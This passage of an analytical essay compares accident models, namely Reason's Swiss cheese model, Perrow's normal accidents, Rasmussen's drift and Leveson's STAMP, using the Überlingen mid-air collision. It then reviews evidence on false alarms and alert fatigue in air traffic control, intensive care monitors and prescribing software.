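After any accident, an investigator can name something that would have prevented it, call that a safeguard and describe its absence as a hole. An accident's fit with the diagram is therefore no evidence for the diagram. However, some of the claims Reason attached to it can be tested. Researchers could count latent conditions at several plants and see whether the plants with more of them later have more accidents, as he predicted in 1988. They could also measure how often safeguards fail together and compare that with the rate expected if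 they failed independently.

A model that cannot be tested might still help people communicate, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. He showed them the diagram from 2000 with the labels for hazards and losses hidden, and asked what its parts meant. Only 31% identified an active error as one of the holes, and 48% said the arrow was the path from a hazard to a patient's harm. To make the system safer, 89% would plug a hole and 32% would add a slice.

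Perneger decided for himself which answers were correct, although he had told respondents that there were no right or wrong ones. The respondents, who volunteered at a conference or through quality-related websites, may also differ from the profession as a whole. But they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues, who are therefore unlikely to be less confused. Perneger attributes the confusion partly to Reason's revisions, which changed unsafe acts from a separate slice in 1990 to holes in later versions.

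Larouzee and Le Coze think this looseness partly explains the model's success, because engineers, managers and regulators can use one picture without first agreeing on every detail. They also argue that critics have mostly attacked the drawing from 2000 and ignored the earlier ones. For example, a 1995 version showed feedback between levels of the organisation, but hardly anyone adopted it. Wiegmann has similarly defended the model by arguing that people often misunderstand the theory behind the diagram.

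This defends Reason's thinking better than it defends the model in use, because investigators and hospital staff have mostly learned the simple drawing. If 85 self-declared experts disagree about what a hole is, appealing to the full theory will not help much in a meeting about a recent error. Some revisions have tried to improve the drawing itself. *Hot cheese*, for instance, offers a more flexible version in response to complaints that the original is too simple and static.

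Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics had reputations to make or rival methods to sell. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the critics are right, and Reason and Wreathall had a consultancy of their own. The more important dispute is whether the picture leads people to look for the wrong kind of cause. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still classes it as a chain-of-events model, alongside a 1930s model that depicts an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that it is systemic, because it includes senior decision-makers as well as the people at the controls. Nancy Leveson and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker reject it because it treats an organisation as a set of separate parts whose failures add up.

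## The view that accidents come from interactions and lost control

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. Nobody could examine the wreck, but the review board thought the engines had probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that sensors in the lander's legs could briefly signal a touchdown when the legs unfolded. In the board's account, the software stored this false signal, treated it as a landing and cut the engines. The software met its specification, which did not mention false signals from the legs.

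On this explanation, no part broke, and an engineer who checked the sensors, software and engines separately against their specifications would have passed all three. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that most accident models are based on the assumption that accidents come from component failures, so people who use them try to make components more reliable or plan for them to fail. She thinks this worked for simpler electromechanical machines but not for today's systems, which combine software, people and organisations. A defender of the layered-defence model could call the gap in the specification a latent condition and draw it as a hole, but this is much easier after the crash. Beforehand, someone looking for weak safeguards would have had little reason to ask how one working part might cause another to do the wrong thing.

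### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission and developed his ideas in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties together make some accidents unavoidable. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought a nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled. By "normal" he meant that accidents were inherent in such a system, even if they were rare.

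At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into the reactor. A gauge on a connected tank showed the water level rising, and operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the pumps. The gauge was correct, but the tank was filling while the reactor was losing water, because water was escaping through the stuck valve at the top of the tank and steam forming elsewhere was pushing more water into the tank. The operators deprived the reactor of cooling by applying a sensible rule to an accurate reading. However, the accident needed a broken valve to start it, so interactions alone don't explain it.

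Perrow also argued that adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. One of his examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The designers had added the plate as a safety measure.

Some invented figures show how this could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a hazard would cause 1,000 accidents per million operations without safeguards, and each safeguard independently stops 90% of the accidents that reach it. Suppose also that the interaction between each pair of safeguards causes 0.1 accidents per million operations. With *n* safeguards there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

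| Safeguards | Accidents they fail to stop | Accidents from interactions | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.01 |

The fifth safeguard does more harm than good. If bad interactions were a hundred times rarer, the sixth would be the last to help. Perrow's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a limit on useful safeguards, but a designer can't locate that limit without estimating how common bad interactions are, and designers fail to foresee these interactions.

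Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure, and analysts may call a system complex only after it has had an accident. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed complex and tightly coupled but had good safety records. They credited training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting junior staff stop an operation. Perrow could reply that these systems have just not had their accident yet, which makes his theory difficult to test.

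### Rasmussen's drift towards the edge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen focused on how work changes over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to push work towards the accident boundary, and this can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk.

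People notice the first two boundaries every day, through budgets and tiredness, but they may discover the third only by crossing it. Rasmussen thought that layers of defence could make this worse. If one person skips a check and the other safeguards prevent an accident, the shortcut looks safe and others adopt it. Somebody else may be relaxing a second check for the same reason. He proposed making the boundary of safe work visible and training people to recover near it, because he expected a safety campaign to work only while managers kept pushing it.

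Rasmussen's account resembles Diane Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but he put more weight on cost and effort than on how a group comes to interpret evidence. The hindsight problem applies to both, because most organisations are always looking for cheaper and easier ways to work, and an investigator who calls a change "drift" usually knows that an accident followed it.

### Accidents as lost control

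Leveson acknowledges that her approach builds on Rasmussen's work. The basic unit of her model, STAMP, is a control loop. The relief valve at Three Mile Island can illustrate each part:

1. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, tries to keep something within safe limits. Here it was the operators.
2. The controller issues a control action, in this case the signal telling the valve to close.
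3. The action is supposed to change the controlled process, which was the flow of water through the reactor.
4. Feedback about the process returns to the controller. The operators had a light on the panel, which went out.
5. The controller uses the feedback to update a model of the process, meaning a belief about its current state and how it behaves. The operators came to believe that the valve was shut.
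6. The controller chooses the next action on the basis of that model.

Because the light was misleading, the operators based their later actions on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition. The same kind of loop connects organisations. A regulator issues rules to an airline and receives reports and inspection results, and it too can act on outdated information.

In STAMP, a dismissed warning is feedback that reached the operator without correcting the operator's model. To explain the event, an investigator has to go beyond recording that the crew ignored the warning and find out what they believed and why that belief was reasonable given what they had seen, read and practised. At Marshall, for instance, operators believed there was a vapour gap in the pipe because an analyst they trusted had told them so, and they expected a vapour gap to trigger a leak alarm.

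The three explanations of dismissed warnings fit at different points in this loop. After false alarms, operators learn to give a warning little weight. An operator with a high workload may miss the warning or update their model of the system incorrectly. Commitment to a plan or deference to a senior colleague can keep an operator from revising the old model. An investigator can use STAMP to place each explanation in the loop, but not to determine which is most common.

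### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany on courses that crossed near the town of Überlingen. One was a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their units coordinate, and an automated voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

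The table follows the reconstruction in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins ordering the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
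| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS "says climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. Both aircraft therefore descended, and all 71 people died.

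Either source of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The instructions conflicted partly by chance. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS sent it down and the Tupolev up. The controller's paperwork showed the Tupolev descending to 35,000 feet later in its flight, so it was the natural aircraft for the controller to send down. If the Tupolev had been slightly lower than the Boeing, its crew would presumably have received the same instruction to descend from TCAS and the controller.

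TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft that would now be told to climb had to be already more than 100 feet above the other. Here both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made TCAS less trustworthy. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have produced a reversal in time to separate the aircraft if the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

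A similar conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS had occurred in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant the other aircraft, a DC-10. TCAS instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. He then dived to pass beneath the DC-10, and the aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres. About 100 people on the 747 were injured. Japan's investigators published their final report in July 2002, after the collision over Überlingen.

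### What the Zurich controller could know

Much had already gone wrong in Zurich before the Überlingen collision, so the accident is not a pure case of sound parts interacting badly. The controller was alone, moving between two workstations with separate radio frequencies, while a delayed Airbus approached the airport at Friedrichshafen. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines for planned work, and the backup line was faulty, so he spent time trying to reach Friedrichshafen. The same work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar without his knowledge. The alert would have warned him almost two minutes before he gave his order. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried 11 times to phone him.

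When the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. In STAMP's terms, his model of the situation was that the Tupolev was descending and the Boeing was flying level, which had been true a few seconds earlier. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the first refresh that clearly showed the Boeing's descent came eight seconds before the collision. TCAS did not automatically send its instructions to the ground. The Boeing's crew called as soon as the frequency was free, but the Airbus called at the same time on the other frequency.

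Rasmussen's account fits the staffing of night shifts in Zurich. These shifts once had three controllers, so that two could work while the third took a break. When traffic was light, the third took a longer break than planned. Management then cut the shift to two because of a staff shortage, but the long breaks continued, leaving one controller at work. The BFU found that managers had known about this for years and tolerated it.

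Skyguide had also received warnings. In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone. Two other close calls had happened at Zurich in the daytime with one controller per sector, and Swiss investigators and the aviation regulator had both expressed concern. Skyguide answered that the practice was common internationally. Nobody had objectively assessed the risk. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide later accepted that its controller training and safety management had not been working properly.

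### Why the captain kept descending

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor sitting in the right-hand seat. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS "says climb", the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. He appears to have overruled a correct warning.

But the controller's urgent order to descend had come seven seconds before the TCAS instruction, and the crew had already begun to obey it. The controller soon repeated the order and added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. If that had still been true, descending would have been safe. The crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height they could not reliably judge its altitude.

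Their manuals gave them little help, because one passage described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, while another prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, the crew had never practised with it in a simulator, and the airline said its pilots had not encountered a real TCAS alert. The BFU thought the captain might not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction. A pilot who did not know this could take "climb" as just a second opinion, without realising that it also meant the Boeing was probably about to descend.

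The BFU could not tell whether his decision came from this gap in his knowledge, his confidence in the controller or doubts about TCAS, but found it understandable from his point of view. It also found signs of a steep authority gradient. The copilot, who had no official duties that night because the instructor had taken his seat, raised the TCAS instruction twice without insisting on it. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Plans and rank therefore still help to explain why the warning was dismissed, but analysts using STAMP would also ask where the captain's beliefs about TCAS came from.

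Answering that question means describing events as each person experienced them. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began by building a more detailed timeline from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. With enough effort, an analyst using this method can make almost any belief look reasonable, so the account should keep the contrary evidence. Here that evidence includes the passage forbidding what the crew did, and the navigator's remark, as the controller gave his last instruction, that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them.

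### Looking for unsafe commands in advance

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, uses STAMP to look for hazards before an accident. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the control loops. They check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they identify what could lead a controller to act unsafely, such as missing feedback or a wrong model, and turn the findings into design requirements. The BFU did not use STPA, but events at Überlingen illustrate all four kinds of unsafe control action.

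| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | Nobody told the Tupolev's crew to stop descending once the Boeing was descending too |
| A controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The Zurich controller repeated his order to descend after TCAS had sent the Boeing down |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | His first order came a minute after the last moment when a normal descent would have kept the required separation |
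| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The Tupolev continued down through 35,000 feet, the altitude he had assigned |

The second row shows the method's main advantage. "Descend" is a good order, and testing the controller, his radio or his radar would reveal nothing wrong. The order is dangerous only in a particular context, which STPA requires the analyst to write down. A list of safeguards and their failure rates has no obvious place to record an order that is safe at one moment and deadly seven seconds later.

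The drawback is that the analysis grows quickly. Ten control actions, four questions and five contexts give 200 combinations, and the analyst still has to think of the right contexts. Leveson writes that in her experience the new approach is more effective, cheaper and easier to use than older techniques. She developed the method herself, so comparisons in which different teams analyse the same accident are a better test.

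### Hollnagel and Dekker

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker go further in rejecting the search for failed parts. Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues that people constantly adjust their work to limited time and information. These adjustments usually make things go well, but occasionally several combine to cause an accident, so he wants organisations to study ordinary successful work as well as failures. Dekker argues that disasters can grow out of small, banal decisions by normal people in normal organisations, and that investigators who look for a broken component and cannot find one will end up blaming a person. He sees the Swiss cheese model as a product of what he calls a Cartesian-Newtonian worldview, with separate parts and simple lines from cause to effect. Reason's critics also disagree with one another, and Leveson has accused Hollnagel of attacking straw men.

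### Hopkins's defence of Reason

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks Leveson has done the same thing to Reason. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, quotes her as saying that Reason had reinvented the old domino model with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. In a row of dominoes, each knocks over the next, but in Reason's model one failed safeguard does not normally make the others fail.

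Hopkins distinguishes sufficient causes, which make an outcome inevitable, as pushing the first domino does, from necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have happened. The holes in Reason's model are necessary causes. Investigators need only these to make recommendations, because removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Such causes are endless. For example, an injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home that day. Hopkins therefore suggests concentrating on the causes that somebody could control.

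Hopkins rejects four other claims he attributes to Leveson: that using Reason's model means looking for a single root cause, emphasising human error, discounting systemic factors and overlooking groundwork laid years before the accident. Reason's account of latent conditions answers all four, and Hopkins's argument is the stronger one here. He was writing for a volume in Reason's honour and had based some of his own work on the model, but readers can check his argument against Reason's diagrams.

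Hopkins's reply to Dekker is also mostly convincing. Small causes can have large effects in Newtonian physics, as when a light pull on a trigger kills someone, so disasters with small causes don't count against Reason's model. An investigator can also learn that a certain check would have helped without being able to predict the future. Hopkins is less persuasive when he calls hindsight a virtue as long as the aim is prevention rather than blame. Hindsight can also distort recommendations, for example by leading an investigator to ask for more vigilance when the operators needed better information.

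Hopkins concludes that there is nothing wrong with STAMP and that it is "very similar" to Reason's approach. That seems right about organisational causes, but the two still differ in one respect, because Reason's diagram does not show a safeguard adding to the danger, as the terrain alert did on Flight 223 and TCAS did at Überlingen. By the BFU's account, the Überlingen collision would not have happened if TCAS had issued no instructions, so those instructions were a necessary cause even though both units worked as designed.

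Hopkins could answer that the real safeguard was TCAS together with two crews who follow its instructions, and that it failed when the Tupolev's crew descended. That is a fair description, and the BFU calls TCAS the "last line of defence". But the same crew also had to carry out the controller's orders, so two supposedly separate slices depend on the same people, and what makes one slice work can make the other fail. An analyst can add this to the cheese diagram as a note, while a STAMP diagram shows from the start that both TCAS and the human controller give orders to the same aircraft.

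STAMP is no easier to refute than Reason's model, since an analyst can always find some missing control or feedback after an accident. It therefore has to be judged by whether people who use it find problems that others miss.

Überlingen gives STAMP less support on that point than it appears to, because people had already found the problem without using STAMP. In 1998 Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published a leaflet on TCAS training saying that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. The leaflet had no legal force for either airline. The international rules still left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the International Civil Aviation Organization did not clearly require them to follow TCAS over a controller until November 2003.

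## Would fewer and truer warnings be answered better?

A rule can require pilots to follow TCAS over a controller. In hospitals and control rooms, the more common proposal is to remove false warnings, in the hope that people will take the rest seriously. This should work if operators dismiss warnings mainly because so many are false. If they are overloaded, it should help only by reducing their workload. A habit of ignoring warnings might fade slowly once the false ones stop. People committed to a plan would probably carry on much as before.

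### Controllers who act before the alert

In the United States, software follows aircraft on radar and gives controllers a conflict alert when two seem about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. It classed 45% as false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%, apparently between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. These controllers were also no slower to respond, and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

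A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five facilities and found that aircraft did not lose separation more often where false alerts were more common. It probably uses nearly the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

This is the main field evidence against the cry-wolf effect, but it conflicts with the laboratory results less than it seems to. Even at a false-alert rate of 58%, 42% of alerts were true, and most responses in Getty and colleagues' experiment were still quick at that level. A comparison of five centres could also miss a modest effect.

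Controllers also depend less on the alarm than most laboratory subjects do. Keeping aircraft apart is their main job, and they watch the same radar tracks that the software uses, so they have often seen a conflict before the alert and can check the alert at a glance. Students tested by Manzey and colleagues also answered far more of their alarms once they could check them. Consistent with this explanation, Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. If false alerts do any harm in these centres, they most likely do so in conflicts of that kind.

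An earlier report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared alerts with recordings of what controllers said, apparently using data from the same five centres. En-route controllers did not respond to 62% of 231 conflict alerts. When controllers there or nearer airports did respond, they had done so before the alert for 67% of the aircraft. Many alerts concerned military or training flights whose paths the controllers had already arranged, and 31% of the en-route alerts lasted no longer than one radar update. The report estimates that up to 87% of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. It recommends that the FAA make reducing these alerts a top priority, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the software.

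The 87% is much higher than Wickens and colleagues' 45% because it includes true alerts about conflicts the controller had already dealt with. But Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted an alert as a nuisance whenever nobody answered it and no error followed, so they would have included an alert about a real conflict that a controller carelessly ignored and that luckily led to no error. They acknowledged that their data did not show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance, and they took their evidence of desensitisation from other fields.

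None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out rare errors. If the alerts were independent, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as about 1 in 500.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2023 study by Diack, Blundell and Li, examined a West African control centre where false alerts were far more common. Over 11 months, 313 of the centre's 315 conflict alerts (99.4%) were false. In 229 cases the software had mistaken one aircraft for two because its radar and satellite-based positions did not line up. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they simply inhibited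 them. The centre averaged about one alert a day, so checking each one took little time, which may be why most controllers still did it. But these are the controllers' own reports, and two true alerts are too few to show whether those who inhibited alerts would have missed a true one.

### Alarms at the bedside

Nurses can also check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they hear far more alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. In 31 days, monitors attached to 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages or brief text, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour from their beds alone, while industrial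 standards give 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage.

Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, accuracy ranged from 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal without immediate treatment. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment, leaving about 12 that did.

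Some of the noise arose because the hospital had made several alarms audible that the manufacturer had set to appear only as text. One was for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that can last for days. Changing such a setting takes almost no effort and removes little that staff would act on. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

The paper did not measure how staff responded to the alarms. As an example of the danger, it describes a widely reported case from 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. But that term covers several of the explanations in this report. The nurses may have missed the alarms, or dismissed them and then forgotten.

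Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms. Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, tested software designed to fix three of the faults that Drew and colleagues had identified. They worked for GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, and they measured the number of false alarms. Fewer false alarms help patients who are trying to sleep, but a lower number does not show that nurses reach a patient in danger any sooner.

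### The alerts that prescribers override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly, and it records how they respond. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Only five of the studies assessed patient outcomes.

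A high override rate may mean that the alerts are poor. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors therefore override about 76 rightly and 14 wrongly, and accept 10. Most of these decisions are right, but even if all 10 accepted alerts deserve action, doctors still override 14 of the 24 that do, which is more than half.

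Researchers usually call this alert fatigue, but they rarely say how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, and comparing how often doctors override different kinds of alert. Fatigue is likely if doctors override every kind at a similarly high rate, but if the rates differ, they may be misjudging one kind in particular.

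The comparison is useful, although different rates are not evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because an operator who learns from experience will trust each kind of alert according to how often it is true. If operators learn this way, removing false allergy alerts should improve the response to allergy alerts and do little for the others. If the problem is overload, removing them should improve the response to every kind of alert.

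*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrow set of alerts, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024. The acceptance rate was 60% in both the first and last years, which shows no sign of fatigue by Ray and colleagues' measure. The patient's history made a much larger difference. Prescribers accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% of the rest, as calculated from the published counts.

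Commitment to an existing treatment could produce this gap, and more accurate alerts would not close it. But a patient who has already taken a drug without trouble is less likely to be harmed by it, so many of these overrides may have been sensible. Differences between departments may also explain part of the gap. Emergency staff accepted 96% of their alerts, while rheumatologists, who treat long-term joint disease, accepted only 43%.

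### Hospitals that cut their alerts

The strongest evidence that showing fewer alerts changes what doctors do comes from Dutch intensive care units. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues switched units in random order to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug interactions. *Computerised Decision Support Alerts for High Risk Drug Combinations*, a news summary, reports that patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations. The German review adds that the trial covered 9,887 patients, that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

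The random order makes it unlikely that some other improvement in care explains the result. The 12% reduction is modest, but some of the remaining combinations were probably justified, since a very sick patient may need both drugs. The trial is also only a partial test of pruning alerts, because some of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so the new system added warnings there.

Pharmacists also respond to narrow alerts. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review, describes a system that warned them about eight dangerous pairs of drugs. The rate at which they dispensed these pairs fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions. In a randomised trial in the same review, alerts based on patients' laboratory results cut the share of unsuitable drugs or doses from 49% to 33%. Both studies added alerts without removing existing ones, so they show that people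 act on well-targeted warnings, but not that other warnings had been causing people to miss them.

These trials may also understate the long-term benefit of pruning alerts if habit is part of the problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* says that false alerts can make overriding automatic. A doctor who has overridden thousands of them may keep doing so for months after most have been removed.

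### Thirty-nine tablets

In July 2013, four months after Drew and colleagues recorded the alarms for their study, UCSF's children's hospital gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed the university's division of hospital medicine, investigated the case for a book and for the magazine series *The Overdose* (2015).

Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, and the usual dose of 5 mg per kilogram came to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to 160 mg. She typed 160, but the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied the two figures,

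160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg,

which is about 38½ tablets. By Wachter's account, an overdose alert appeared on the doctor's screen and another on the pharmacist's, and both clicked past it. A robot then packed the tablets exactly as ordered.

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed like a lot to the nurse, Brooke Levitt, and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the bar code on the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed a dose of 39. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He had a seizure but recovered.

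More accurate alerts might well have stopped the doctor or the pharmacist. *The Overdose* describes alerts as so common that both professions learn to ignore them, and a dose nearly 39 times too high would have stood out among a few serious warnings. Better alerts would not have helped the nurse, Levitt, who received no warning. She was the only person known to have suspected the dose, but she was reassured when the scanner, which she had good reason to trust, accepted the tablets. It had only checked them against the order, which was wrong. Her reliance on the scan is an example of automation bias, while the head nurse being busy is an example of workload.

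### When pruning costs lives

The alerts on Garcia's order were true, and a badly designed filter could have removed them along with the false ones. A true warning was lost this way on 6 August 1997, when a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The FAA had a system there to warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but had disabled it over almost its entire range because of nuisance alerts. The NTSB found that the system would otherwise have given a warning about a minute before the crash.

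The NTSB later recommended smaller zones in which these low-altitude warnings are suppressed. Allendoerfer and colleagues call this reasonable because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but argue that leaving nuisance alerts in place may be the greater risk. They propose something like a snooze button that would let a controller silence an alert. The alert would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later or if the expected loss of separation came much closer.

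The cockpit ground-proximity warning is a stronger argument for tolerating false alarms. The FAA made it compulsory on US airliners after a TWA Boeing 727 hit a Virginia mountainside in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Early versions measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they could give a false warning over a ridge and very little notice of a cliff ahead. Pilots complained about them and sometimes ignored them. Even so, crashes into terrain became much rarer among US airlines. The warnings for controllers were introduced in the same decade, so the decline cannot be attributed to the cockpit system alone.

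In the 1990s engineers added a terrain map and the aircraft's position to the system, so it could detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. This better information gave pilots earlier warnings and fewer false ones without raising the warning threshold.

Pilots can still dismiss the improved terrain warning system, even though it is highly reliable. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing 45 people. Its terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds earlier. The captain thought he was over flat country, and Indonesian investigators concluded that he switched the warning off because he assumed the terrain database was at fault.

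Whether pruning prevents more accidents depends on how well people already respond. Suppose that operators answer a share *r* of true warnings. Pruning removes a share *s* of the true warnings, and operators then answer a share *r*′ of those that remain. More hazards receive an answer only if

*r*′ × (1 − *s*) > *r*.

If doctors answer 20% of true interaction alerts and a filter removes 10% of the true alerts, patients benefit if doctors answer just over 22% of the true alerts that remain. If pilots answer 95% of true terrain warnings, the same filter does harm even if they answer every remaining one, because that is only 90% of the original number. Filtering therefore makes more sense for prescribing alerts than for terrain warnings, unless the filter removes almost no true warnings. This calculation leaves out the time saved by fewer interruptions, which may be the larger benefit in a busy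 hospital.

### A trial that could settle it

If a trial only removed false alerts, the cause of any improvement would be unclear, because doctors would see fewer alerts and a larger share of them would be true. Adding a third group would separate the two effects. The table uses invented figures for hospital wards where doctors normally see 100 alerts a week, 10 of them true.

| Group | Alerts the doctors see | Share that are true |
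|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 100 | 10% |
| A random half go to a pharmacist instead | 50 | 10% |
| Half removed, all of them false | 50 | 20% |

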